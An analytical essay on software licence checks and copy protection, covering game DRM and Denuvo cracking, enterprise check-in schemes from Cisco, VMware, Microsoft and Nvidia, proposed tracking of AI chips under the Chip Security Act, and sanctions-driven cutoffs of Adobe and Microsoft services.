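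Ubisoft said its DRM had succeeded in reducing piracy, and its chief executive, Yves Guillemot, said that 93–95% of PC games came from illegal sources. Galaxus, a Swiss retailer that publishes technology news, reports a similar claim from the head of another games company, Bohemia Interactive, and notes that nobody can now verify either. Independent evidence from the time points to lower figures. Anders Drachen of Aalborg University and his colleagues tracked game downloads on the file-sharing network BitTorrent for three months from late 2010. They identified about 12.6 million unique peers and concluded that earlier estimates of piracy were too high, according to PC Gamer's *BitTorrent study finds game piracy not as rampant as some have claimed*. Their count can't show the true piracy rate because they measured only BitTorrent, and only for those three months.

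Even an accurate piracy rate would not be enough to calculate how many sales Ubisoft lost. At Guillemot's figure of 95%, there are 19 pirated copies for every paid one. If one pirate in 100 would have bought the game had no free copy existed, ending piracy would raise sales by 19%. If only one in 1,000 would have bought it, sales would rise by less than 2%.

Ubisoft abandoned its always-online requirement in stages. Towards the end of 2010 it quietly replaced the constant connection in its existing games with a single check at each launch. In 2011 it brought the requirement back for *Driver: San Francisco*, which crackers also defeated, and for *From Dust*, which it had said before release would need only one activation. It later removed the requirement from *From Dust* with a patch. In September 2012 Ubisoft employees told an interviewer that future games would need only one activation,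 at installation. Ubisoft would probably not have given up the constant connection if it had protected sales as well as the company claimed, unless the complaints and support costs outweighed the gain.

Two years later Ubisoft released *The Crew*, which needed a constant connection, followed by *The Division* and *For Honor*. These games relied heavily on multiplayer, unlike the 2010 games, so the servers supplied part of what customers were buying. Fans needed nearly a year and a half after the shutdown to get *The Crew* running again, whereas *Silent Hunter 5* was reportedly cracked in less than a day.

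### Cracked copies of Creative Cloud

Adobe's move to subscriptions in 2013 didn't stop people cracking Photoshop either. Consumerist reported cracked copies soon after the subscription version came out that June. Despite the name Creative Cloud, Photoshop and its monthly licence check still ran on the customer's own computer. The check cut off lapsed subscribers with genuine copies when the grace period ended, but it didn't affect copies from which somebody had removed it.

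Adobe's subscription made cracked copies less attractive. Their users got no online storage or other services tied to an Adobe account, and had to wait for another crack whenever Adobe released a new version. A pirated copy of the old Creative Suite had been much closer to the paid one, because paying customers received few later additions.

Creative Cloud's membership doubled between May and December 2013 despite cracks, though nobody knows how much faster it would have grown without them. Adobe's most important customers were probably the least tempted to use them. A design agency using cracked software would risk a legal claim and have no technical support if a file failed to open before a deadline. A student at home risked much less, but was also less likely to have paid $50 a month.

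### How long Denuvo lasts

Denuvo, an anti-tamper system that publishers add to PC games, provides the best evidence of how long a local check survives, because many publishers have used it since its launch with *FIFA 15* in 2014. When a player first starts a protected game, Denuvo's servers issue a ticket tied to that computer. The ticket normally stays valid until the player changes the hardware or software, so the game needs reactivation only occasionally. Everything else happens on the player's computer. The security company Irdeto bought Denuvo's Austrian developer in 2018.

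Denuvo was hard to crack in its early years. In 2016, PC Gamer found a growing list of uncracked games on a Reddit forum that tracked them, though the forum's organiser and the company's representative both expected Denuvo's dominance to end. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, Denuvo games released between 2014 and 2022 usually went uncracked for their first 12 weeks. By early 2026 that protection was ending, and Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo’s Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End?* describes delays shrinking from months to weeks.

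In late 2025, pirates released a bypass that lets a game run without a valid ticket while leaving Denuvo in place. They could adapt it to one title after another with little extra work. Separately, a cracker known as voices38 was removing Denuvo entirely from selected new games, including *Resident Evil Requiem*. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* reported that on 27 April 2026 the pirates' own list of single-player Denuvo games that nobody had cracked or bypassed fell to zero. The headline somewhat overstates this, because many of the games had only been bypassed and the list left out virtual-reality titles. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* attributed the claim of full defeat to the hackers.

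Irdeto's head of communications, Daniel Butschek, said the company was preparing updated versions for games affected by the bypasses and that the changes would not reduce performance, according to The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Been Broken*. In September, Irdeto sued the hacker voices38, alleging cracks for at least 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

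How long a game stays protected now depends on whether we count bypasses. Capcom's *Pragmata* was bypassed two days before release, according to Outlook Respawn, but a full crack took about a month, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *Denuvo koruması bir kez daha aşıldı*. The difference matters to players because using a bypass meant switching off some of Windows' security features. Full cracks have also come sooner, and Techopedia's *Lego Batman Crack Creates DRM Nightmare for Denuvo* reports one on the day that year's *LEGO Batman* game came out. *Phantom Blade Zero* lasted a few weeks before voices38 cracked it in November, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. Techdirt's opinion piece *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* concludes that Denuvo is now useless, which goes too far if a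 major release can still get several weeks of protection from it.

The publisher 2K Games and Denuvo reportedly responded to the bypasses by adding a check-in to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. The ticket now expires after 14 days, and the game won't load until the player connects for a new one. Tom's Hardware explains that the bypass can't supply a new ticket because only Denuvo's servers can issue it. A full crack can still remove the check, since the game itself remains on the player's machine. The 14-day rule therefore helps against bypasses, which are faster and easier to make, until somebody fully cracks the game.

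The lawsuit has had mixed results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands*, by late September the group behind the bypass had reportedly disbanded and a well-known piracy forum had removed its links. Other crackers carried on, and Tom's Hardware expected someone to replicate the bypass fairly easily. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that subpoenas to Discord, Reddit and Valve failed to identify the cracker voices38. Denuvo said one of the accounts it had linked to voices38 disappeared on the day the court approved the subpoenas.

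### What a crack costs, week by week

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue publishers lose when somebody cracks Denuvo. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest PC games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Because most publishers keep sales figures private, he approximated sales using the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players. He compared how these measures fell over time in games with and without a crack.

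The comparison works only if the timing of a crack is close to random. If crackers went first for the biggest hits, or for games that were about to fade anyway, the difference in revenue might reflect the kind of game more than piracy. Volckmann checked and found no characteristic that predicted a quick crack. Expensive or well-reviewed games weren't cracked sooner than others, according to heise's *Games*. This supports his method, though he could test only characteristics he could measure.

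KitGuru reports that a game lost around 19% of its revenue in each week that a crack was available. The total loss, as a share of lifetime revenue, is k × R, where k is the share of weekly revenue lost to the crack and R is the share of lifetime revenue still to come when the crack appears. App2Top reports that Volckmann estimates the total loss at about 20% for a crack in the release week, 5% after six weeks and almost nothing after 12. With k at about 20%, a 5% loss at six weeks implies that a quarter of the revenue was still to come. This would happen if the remaining revenue halved every three weeks, which also gives a loss of about 1% at 12 weeks. The table's estimates for three and nine weeks assume this rate of halving.

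| When the crack appears | Revenue still to come | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | 100% | 20% |
| 3 weeks | 50% | 10% (interpolated) |
| 6 weeks | 25% | 5% |
| 9 weeks | 13% | 2.5% (interpolated) |
| 12 weeks | 6% | close to zero |

Across all the games, heise puts the average loss to piracy in the first 12 weeks at 15%, with a median of 20%. Volckmann concluded that publishers had little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, since by then a crack makes almost no difference and removing the system might win a few sales from customers who dislike it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

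Reviews and player counts are imperfect proxies for sales. A publisher might cut the price in the same month that a crack appears, or buyers might leave fewer reviews as a game ages. The sample also ends before the 2026 bypasses, so it covers a period when pirates had to wait for most new games. If players now expect a free copy within days, more of them may wait for it, and early losses could be larger than Volckmann found.

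A more basic limit is that every game in the sample launched with Denuvo. If 4% of potential buyers refuse to buy any game that has it, cracked and uncracked games lose those buyers equally, and the comparison can't detect the loss. Volckmann's estimates therefore show what Denuvo saves while it works, but don't subtract the sales it drives away.

The best evidence that DRM can reduce sales comes from music. The four major record companies removed DRM from their catalogues at different times in the late 2000s, so the economist Laurina Zhang could compare albums that had lost it with albums that still had it. In a 2018 paper in *Management Science*, she found that removing DRM raised digital sales by about 10%. Sales rose by about 30% for less popular albums but didn't rise for the most popular ones, perhaps because sharing helps people discover obscure music, while hits are already well known.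 A big-budget game in its first month resembles the hit albums, so her result doesn't contradict Volckmann's, but it suggests that a small studio with an unknown game has more to lose from DRM than a large publisher has.

### Why a check that fails can still pay

Volckmann's estimates imply that a game that would earn $50 million on PC if it were never cracked would earn $40 million if it were cracked in its release week, and $47.5 million if its protection lasted six weeks. Those six weeks of protection are worth $7.5 million to the publisher, minus Denuvo's fee and any sales lost to people who avoid games that use it. Another six weeks would add only about $2 million, and protection after that would add almost nothing. It can therefore make sense for a publisher to pay for protection that it knows will eventually be cracked.

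Removing a check takes a lot of work once, but copying the result takes almost none. If a crack takes 1,000 hours of skilled work and 500,000 people use it, that is about seven seconds of work per user. Protection that would stop almost everyone working alone can therefore fail once one determined person breaks it, unless each user has to repeat the work, as Petrie suggested an attacker might have to do with chips.

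Once a game is cracked, only the paid copies still contain the check. Tom's Hardware reports that a cracked version of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* ran 15% faster on average than the original, with a minimum frame rate 76% higher. That was one test on an expensive computer, and the crack also removed a second protection program, VMProtect, so Denuvo alone may not account for the difference. A publisher could end this burden on its customers by removing Denuvo once sales have slowed. According to DonanımHaber, Square Enix often does so after about six months, but KitGuru says most companies take around a year.

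The 14-day check reverses this order, because 2K added it to old games. *Marvel's Midnight Suns* came out in December 2022 and *NBA 2K25* in September 2024, so by April 2026 both were far past the 12 weeks in which Volckmann found that protection mattered. 2K may have had other reasons, such as protecting income from in-game purchases in the basketball games. For *Midnight Suns*, the check could have saved very few sales, yet people who bought the game years ago now have to reconnect every two weeks. VGC points out that someone who hasn't opened the game recently may be unable to play it on a handheld computer while travelling. If players' expiry dates are spread evenly and tickets renew only when they run out, a one-day Denuvo server outage would lock out about 7% of players.

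## Check-ins on data-center equipment bought by firms

2K Games could add a 14-day check to games that people had bought years earlier because no single player matters much to a publisher. A company equipping a data center has more influence because it may spend millions of dollars with one supplier, its lawyers read the licence terms, and the supplier hopes to sell to it again in a few years. Some of the largest vendors still require the licensed software on its switches and servers to report usage or renew its licence at regular intervals. AI chips mostly go to organisations of this kind, so these checks are closer precedents than the ones in games.

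### Four checks that data centers already live with

Cisco makes much of the world's networking equipment. Under its original Smart Licensing scheme, a switch or router registered with Cisco's licence server and renewed its authorisation every 30 days. If it made no contact for 90 days, the authorisation expired, and the consequences varied by product. Customers with isolated networks needed either a relay licence server or a special licence reservation, and the most permissive kind of reservation required Cisco's approval.

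In late 2020 Cisco began replacing this scheme on its switches and routers with a looser one, Smart Licensing Using Policy. Customers can use most licences without registering the device first. The device records its own usage, and the customer sends Cisco a report, by default every 90 days for subscriptions. An administrator at an isolated site can carry the report out as a file. If the report is late, the device logs reminders and keeps working.

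Cisco kept a stricter rule for high-speed encryption because the United States restricts exports of strong encryption. Many Cisco routers need an authorisation code before they can encrypt traffic at high speed. Each code works on only one device, and an administrator can install it without connecting the router to Cisco. The code is an activation that never needs renewing. It can stop a buyer from switching on a restricted feature without Cisco's permission, but it can't disable a router that somebody later ships to a forbidden country.

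VMware's software divides a physical server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, and two years later released VMware Cloud Foundation (VCF) 9, which requires a usage report at least every 180 days. If a customer misses a report, existing virtual machines continue to run, but the servers disconnect from the central management system and the customer can't create new virtual machines, according to Broadcom's *Licensing for VMware Cloud Foundation 9.0* (2025). A Broadcom support note adds that no workload operations can start, so a virtual machine that is off when the deadline passes would presumably stay off.

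Sites with no internet connection check in by hand on the same timetable. *Automating VCF 9.0 Operations License Registration Import for Air Gapped Environments* (Lam, 2025) describes how an administrator downloads a registration file from the local management software, uploads it to Broadcom's website from another computer, and brings back a licence file. At least every 180 days, the administrator repeats the process with a usage file.

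According to Broadcom's *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition*, connected sites submit usage reports automatically every day, but an administrator must still update the licences at least once every 180 days. A licence may appear to expire in 2026 although the contract runs until 2028. Customers who forget to update see a warning that their licence has expired, even though their subscription is valid.

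VCF 9 also has a circular dependency, because the program that manages the licences runs in a virtual machine on the servers that need them. Broadcom's *Error* describes a case where an expired licence prevented that virtual machine from starting, and Broadcom's *Cannot apply licences to ESXi hosts and vCenter 9.0* explains that servers with expired licences can't receive new ones while the program is down. An operating licence for AI chips could cause the same problem if the software that fetched renewals ran on a machine that stopped when the licence lapsed.

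Azure Local lets a company run virtual machines on its own servers and manage them through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*, a standard installation must synchronise with Azure at least once every 30 days. If it misses the deadline, existing virtual machines run normally, but nobody can create new ones until it reconnects. Kubernetes clusters on Azure Local, which run software in small, movable packages, may stop working after 30 days offline, according to Microsoft's *Connectivity modes*.

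A separate version of Azure Local runs without a regular connection, but it has been harder to get. According to Microsoft's *Disconnected operations overview*, customers in the trial period needed an enterprise agreement, typically lasting at least three years, and had to show a valid business reason for working offline. They also needed at least three servers for the management software that would otherwise run in Azure. Microsoft has since released this version worldwide, but customers still need its approval.

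Nvidia's software already enforces a check-in for some GPU work. A company that wants several virtual machines to share a GPU needs Nvidia's vGPU software, and each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server. The licence lasts one day by default, and the software renews it several times a day. A virtual machine without a licence gets full performance for its first 20 minutes. The software then caps its frame rate and limits its use of the GPU, and it tightens the cap after 24 hours. Unlike the Cisco, VMware and Azure checks, the vGPU check slows work already under way.

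Companies that run AI models directly on whole GPUs don't need a vGPU licence, so this check doesn't affect most large training clusters. But it shows that Nvidia's customers will accept a daily check on GPUs they own, at least when the check is for a paid optional feature and they can run Nvidia's licence server on their own premises. The customer loads the server with a file that lists the licences it has bought, and can add a second server in case the first fails.

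| | Contact required | Running work after a lapse | New work after a lapse | Option for disconnected sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, since late 2020 | Report every 90 days (subscriptions, default policy) | Continues | Continues, except for export-controlled features that have no code | Reports carried as files, or a relay server |
| VCF 9 | Licence update every 180 days | Continues without central management | Blocked | Files exchanged by hand every 180 days |
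| Azure Local | Every 30 days | Virtual machines continue; Kubernetes clusters may not | No new virtual machines | Separate version, subject to approval |
| Nvidia vGPU | Loan of one day by default | Slows | Slows after 20 minutes | Relay server on the premises |

### Relay licence servers

The best-known relay licence server is the Key Management Service (KMS), which Microsoft lets organisations that buy Windows in volume run on their own premises. It works like this:

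1. An administrator installs a special key on one server, the KMS host, and activates that server with Microsoft over the internet or by telephone.
2. Each computer in the organisation finds the host on the local network and asks it for activation. The host grants none until at least 25 desktop computers, or 5 servers, have asked, which makes KMS useless for most households.
3. An activation lasts 180 days. The computer tries to renew it every seven days, and each success restarts the 180 days.
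4. A computer that can't reach the host for the full 180 days shows reminders that Windows needs activation, but people can continue to use it.

In the notation used for outages, L is 180 days and r is 7 days, so the host can be down for about 173 days before any computer's activation lapses. An outage at Microsoft does not affect computers that use a working host.

In exchange, Microsoft knows that the customer activated a host but gives up knowing how many computers use it. To find out whether a company with 1,000 licences has 3,000 computers, Microsoft has to rely on the contract and an audit. It also can't use KMS to cut off one computer or department that it suspects of cheating.

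The relay also makes piracy easier. A computer using KMS accepts responses from a machine that Microsoft doesn't control, and the protocol doesn't depend on a secret that only Microsoft holds. Years ago, programmers wrote small programs that imitate a KMS host and activate any copy of Windows that sends a request. The method doesn't require modifying Windows, so it carries over easily from one version to the next.

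A better design can limit these losses. The file that Nvidia loads onto a customer's vGPU server fixes how many licences the server can lend, so Nvidia still knows the limit even when it can't see daily use. For AI chips, a regulator could also sign each allowance for one specific chip, as Petrie proposed. A relay could then store and deliver allowances but not create them. A smuggler who stole the chips and the relay would get only the allowances already stored on it.

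Relays don't work for location checks, however, because delay-based verification depends on the landmark server being at a known address. If the customer hosted the landmark, a smuggler could ship it to Shenzhen with the chips, and the chips would respond as quickly as before. The test would show only that the chips were close to the landmark. An isolated data center can therefore use a relay for an operating licence, but to prove where its chips are it needs an in-person visit or a landmark guarded by someone other than the customer.

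### VMware's expired licences, August 2008

A relay server protects customers only against losing contact with the vendor, not against faults in the vendor's software. In late July 2008, VMware released an update to ESX, its main product for running virtual machines. The update contained code meant for test versions, which stopped the product working after a set date, and VMware had forgotten to disable it. When servers' clocks reached 12 August, the software treated its licence as expired, with no relay or vendor server involved.

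Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but administrators couldn't start a machine that was switched off, wake a suspended one, or move a running one to another server. Companies had the most difficulty if they shut machines down overnight and restarted them in the morning, or if they needed to replace a failed machine quickly. Some administrators worked around the fault by setting the date back, which could cause trouble for logs and software that relied on the correct time.

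VMware released a fix within about a day, and its new chief executive, Paul Maritz, apologised. Every affected customer had paid, but no grace period applied because the software did not register the failure as a missed check. Customers who had put off installing the update had no trouble, but a chip regulator would want every chip to run the newest firmware, because old versions are easier to attack. A similar mistake in that firmware could therefore stop all the chips on the same day.

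The fix required only new software, and administrators could install it because the servers still worked. Firmware that stopped a chip from starting would be much harder to repair if the repair had to run on the same chip.

### What firms got by bargaining

Cisco, VMware and Azure Local allow 30 to 180 days between check-ins, compared with 24 hours on the planned Xbox One. All three generally let running work continue after a lapse. Each of the four vendors also offers some way to operate without a connection to it.

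The best evidence that customers pushed for these terms concerns Azure Local. In December 2025 the independent analysts Directions on Microsoft (2025) called the required connection one of the biggest obstacles to its adoption. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced wider availability of the disconnected version and said that customers with strict regulatory requirements had been clear that they needed it. The announcement also covered running large AI models on the latest Nvidia GPUs in fully disconnected data centers. Microsoft is therefore selling a product for sites where a network check on chips would fail.

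Cisco's change fits the same explanation, since its customers had complained for years about registering devices and keeping them in contact. But its documentation gives only the new rules, not what any customer demanded or threatened. Large contracts are usually confidential, and none of the four vendors publishes how often customers miss a deadline or what happens when they do. Vendors might also have chosen mild penalties without pressure from customers. A company that shut down a hospital's servers over a late report would face lawsuits and bad publicity, and it can usually recover unpaid fees by sending an invoice.

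Business customers can't always stop a vendor from adding check-ins. Broadcom stopped selling permanent VMware licences soon after buying the company, and with VCF 9 it began requiring customers to report usage every 180 days to keep their licences valid. Before that, an administrator typically entered a licence key for each product and didn't have to report usage. Many customers disliked the change to subscriptions, but moving thousands of virtual machines to a rival product takes years. Like Adobe's customers, they had bargaining power mainly when they first chose the product. Neoclouds that depend on Nvidia are in a similar position.

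Letting running work continue would also protect an AI developer less than it would protect an ordinary company. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, about one every three hours. If interruptions come at random, the chance that a job that size runs for a day without one is less than 1 in 2,000. If the rate is proportional to the number of chips, a job on 1,000 GPUs has about a 60% chance of running for a day without interruption and about a 4% chance of running for a week.

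The effect of a lapsed licence depends on what the vendor counts as new work. Under a rule like Azure Local's, a developer could still restart a crashed training program inside an existing virtual machine. But if a chip checked its licence each time a program started, a training run that crashed during a lapse could not restart. A neocloud negotiating an operating licence should therefore ask for the right to restart existing jobs, which would protect it better than a promise not to interrupt them.

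### Industry's case against chip tracking

Chipmakers' trade associations have opposed mandatory tracking outright instead of bargaining over check-in intervals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main US association, published its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* on 3 March 2026, about three weeks before the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. In it, the association's president, John Neuffer, rejected blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argued that unproven security features could undermine trust in American chips abroad. His feasibility objection applies much more to the landmark test than to the audits and written confirmations that the bill also permits.

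Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, gave a fuller commercial argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He predicted that Chinese companies would advertise their products as free of tracking, and that friendly countries would have to choose between faster American chips and ones that seemed more private. He also worried that the version then before the committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", ways of checking what customers run on their chips. He called allies' existing doubts about American technology unfounded, but expected them to affect sales anyway. He proposed more money and staff for BIS instead.

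The associations also said that the technology needed years of further testing. The Center for AI Safety's CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because the associations wanted proof that the system worked at global scale before any law required it but opposed the deployment that could provide that proof. The fund has a good point about the scale requirement, though a trial with a few willing customers, which could use Nvidia's existing tool, would avoid the Catch-22. The fund also replied that on-site audits would cover data centers with no connection.

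In June 2026, six firms that track international shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing the bill, according to an NBC News report relayed in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They argued that it would make American chipmakers more competitive. These firms might gain customers from a tracking law, and chipmakers might lose some, so both sides have a financial interest in their forecasts of how it would affect sales.

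### What Nvidia said about feasibility

The industry's claim that tracking might be infeasible became harder to defend on 12 November, when Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could carry out the bill's tracking measures. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Newsroom America and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) both repeated the story without adding a second witness, so it rests on the word of Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill.

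Former congressional staff have described a very different message from Nvidia, according to Semafor reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). The company told staff in 2025 that it could not meet a requirement to locate its chips. It said that doing so would take entirely new technology, which smugglers could easily fool and which would create security weaknesses. One former staffer said the committee spent six months correcting what Nvidia had told other offices.

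The two accounts conflict less if Nvidia's representatives were answering different questions. Nvidia could well build software that reports an honest customer's location, and by December 2025 it had announced a tool that could show which country a chip was in. A check that a well-funded smuggler can't deceive would be much harder to build. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of the delay method at about 20 miles at best, and a well-resourced adversary might still make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. But if Semafor's sources are right that Nvidia called the requirement impossible, the company overstated the difficulty.

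Cost is a weaker objection. Infobae reports that the same Georgetown center concluded in September that signals from the chip would be the cheapest of the bill's options. According to *MIT Technology Review*, they would also be the hardest to evade. When the magazine asked Nvidia about tracking in October, the company didn't answer the question but sent a statement that the diversion of controlled American products was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

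In 2025, Foster planned a bill that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, which he later cosponsored, directs Commerce to require only the tracking. His proposed operating licence would restore the block on unlicensed chips. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for verifying where chips are. That support may not extend to stopping chips from running.

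### Buyers and resellers after 30 November

Very few buyers have commented publicly on Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence. The most detailed reaction comes from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia servers and has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" and that he didn't yet know whether they would slow his business. He said customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

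He complained mostly about the Commerce Department's November rules, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. He was much more relaxed about Nvidia's tool. If promising to install it helped his customers get approval, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". A reseller earns nothing from a shipment while it waits for a licence, so installing a free program that reports a server's location is worthwhile if it speeds up the decision.

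It isn't clear that the tool would have this effect. Nvidia has described it as a way to support BIS audits, which take place after delivery, whereas an exporter needs a licence before shipping. In its announcement, Nvidia also didn't specify which generations of chips the requirement covers or whether BIS would receive data outside audits. A customer willing to confirm its location once a year might object to sending the US government a continuous record.

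Some neoclouds volunteered to try the tool before Nvidia made it compulsory for anyone. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, a Russian report on the May release, names Lambda and Iren as early users that gave Nvidia feedback. The software was free and helped them find faulty or idle GPUs. Their participation is good evidence that neoclouds will install an agent that sends readings to Nvidia, but weak evidence about whether they would accept one that could stop their chips.

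In Southeast Asia, Nvidia has offered cloud companies preferred access to scarce chips if they enrol, which few software vendors could match. Rudometkin's willingness also depended on getting something in return. If chips became plentiful or export licences routine, resellers and neoclouds would have less reason to accept a check that mainly benefits others.

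## When the customer is a state

Rudometkin was happy to install a tracking tool if it helped his customers get their chips. A government considering the same purchase also wants to know who runs the server the tool reports to, and which country's government can give that operator orders.

A player who can't log in loses an evening and can ask for a refund. A firm that is cut off loses money, but it can claim compensation under its contract or place its next order elsewhere. Both have some protection because the vendor wants to keep selling to them. A state has less because the vendor's own government can order the vendor to stop serving it. The vendor normally has to obey, whatever it promised the customer and however much business it loses.

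A few weeks' grace is nearly always enough for a server crash, because crashes happen at times unrelated to the customer's needs and the vendor's staff hurry to repair them. A government, however, cuts off another country during a dispute, possibly when that country most needs its equipment, and has no reason to restore service until it gets what it wants. A 30-day grace period then gives the customer a month to negotiate or find a replacement.

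### Adobe in Venezuela

In August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which froze the Venezuelan government's property in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it. Adobe concluded that the order prohibited almost all transactions between US companies and people in Venezuela, according to Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order (update)* (2019). In early October Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in the country. One exception was Behance, a site where designers show their work (The Register, 2019). Adobe's email to customers, which BetaNews reproduced, gave them until 28 October to download their files, less than three weeks after the news broke.

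Adobe also said at first that it couldn't pay refunds, because the order covered those too. Critics replied that the order targeted Venezuela's government, not ordinary citizens, as Engadget (2019) later recalled. Whether or not they were right about the law, Adobe had an incentive to read the order broadly. It risked penalties if it served someone the order covered, but only complaints if it cut off someone the order didn't cover. Sanctions lawyers call this overcompliance, and it can leave customers without service that no government meant to stop.

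The cutoff ended almost immediately. By 29 October, Adobe had obtained a US government licence to provide its design and document software in Venezuela. On its help page, Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave subscribers 90 free days.

Adobe could make the threat because its subscription software needs periodic renewal. A designer in Caracas who still used a permanent copy of Creative Suite 6 faced little risk. Subscribers got their software back because the US government gave permission, and a Venezuelan court or regulator could have done little to help them.

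### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. It isn't a state, but states fund it, and like many of them it depends on foreign software. On 6 February 2025 Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of Americans and US allies, including Israel. Americans who supply goods or services to a person under such sanctions risk up to 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info article.

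In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. According to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*, the AP reported that Microsoft had blocked the account to comply with the sanctions, while Microsoft told the Belgian magazine DataNews that the court itself had moved Khan's email.

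Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to reporters in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements are compatible with the Associated Press report, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one man lost his account. Microsoft's wording leaves open who disconnected him.

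In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, gave a firmer answer to British MPs worried about their government's reliance on American cloud services. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him saying that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's". He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides which members have working email. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company went back to its 2025 wording but, Briefly adds, still maintains that the court controls its users' access.

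Who closed the account may not matter much to a state considering the same supplier. Either Microsoft, an American company, cut off an international prosecutor under American law, or the court closed his account in response to the same law, perhaps to protect the service for everyone else. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, told Milward the main point was that Khan "was cut off, and this could happen to us".

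The court had become dependent gradually. Herman von Hebel, its chief administrator from 2013, told Justice Info that the nationality of its technology suppliers wasn't discussed in his time. The court wanted to use less paper, and its member states held its budget flat. By 2018, three of its five main software products came from Microsoft. After the sanctions on Khan, staff made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with the court. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company.

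On 9 October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court as a whole. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that dealings with the court are now illegal for Americans unless the Treasury permits them, and that the Treasury issued four general licences the same day. One, General License 13, covers rent, salaries and other running costs, and expires on 7 April 2027. Another, General License 14, covers email, business software and cloud storage, and has no stated end date. This licence doesn't cover the officials whom Washington had already sanctioned individually, or exports that US export law controls separately.

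Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026) appears to reprint a State Department notice about the 180-day licence. According to the notice, the licence gives the court's member states time to address American complaints, and Washington can adjust it according to their progress. Washington is thus openly using a renewable permission as leverage. The software licence isn't tied to the talks in this way, though the Treasury can also change a general licence. According to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, Peter Harrell of Georgetown University thinks the US exempted software to avoid encouraging Europeans who want to replace American technology. If he is right, the fear of losing customers restrained the US government as well as its companies.

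By late October the court had switched to open-source software and moved its finances away from US banks, its registrar told Politico, according to UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position*. Replacing the cloud systems that hold its evidence would take more work than replacing a word processor, and Justice Info reported that the court was still working with Microsoft during the move.

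Microsoft has tried to reassure other governments. In April 2025 it promised to contest in court any order to halt its European cloud, and to arrange for continuity if it seemed likely to lose (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). That November the German software company SAP agreed to keep Microsoft's services running for its government customers if sanctions interrupted them (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown*). Milward also pointed MPs to Azure Local and to encryption with the customer's own keys. The SAP agreement and Azure Local could keep a service running after a cutoff, but encryption only keeps others from reading the data.

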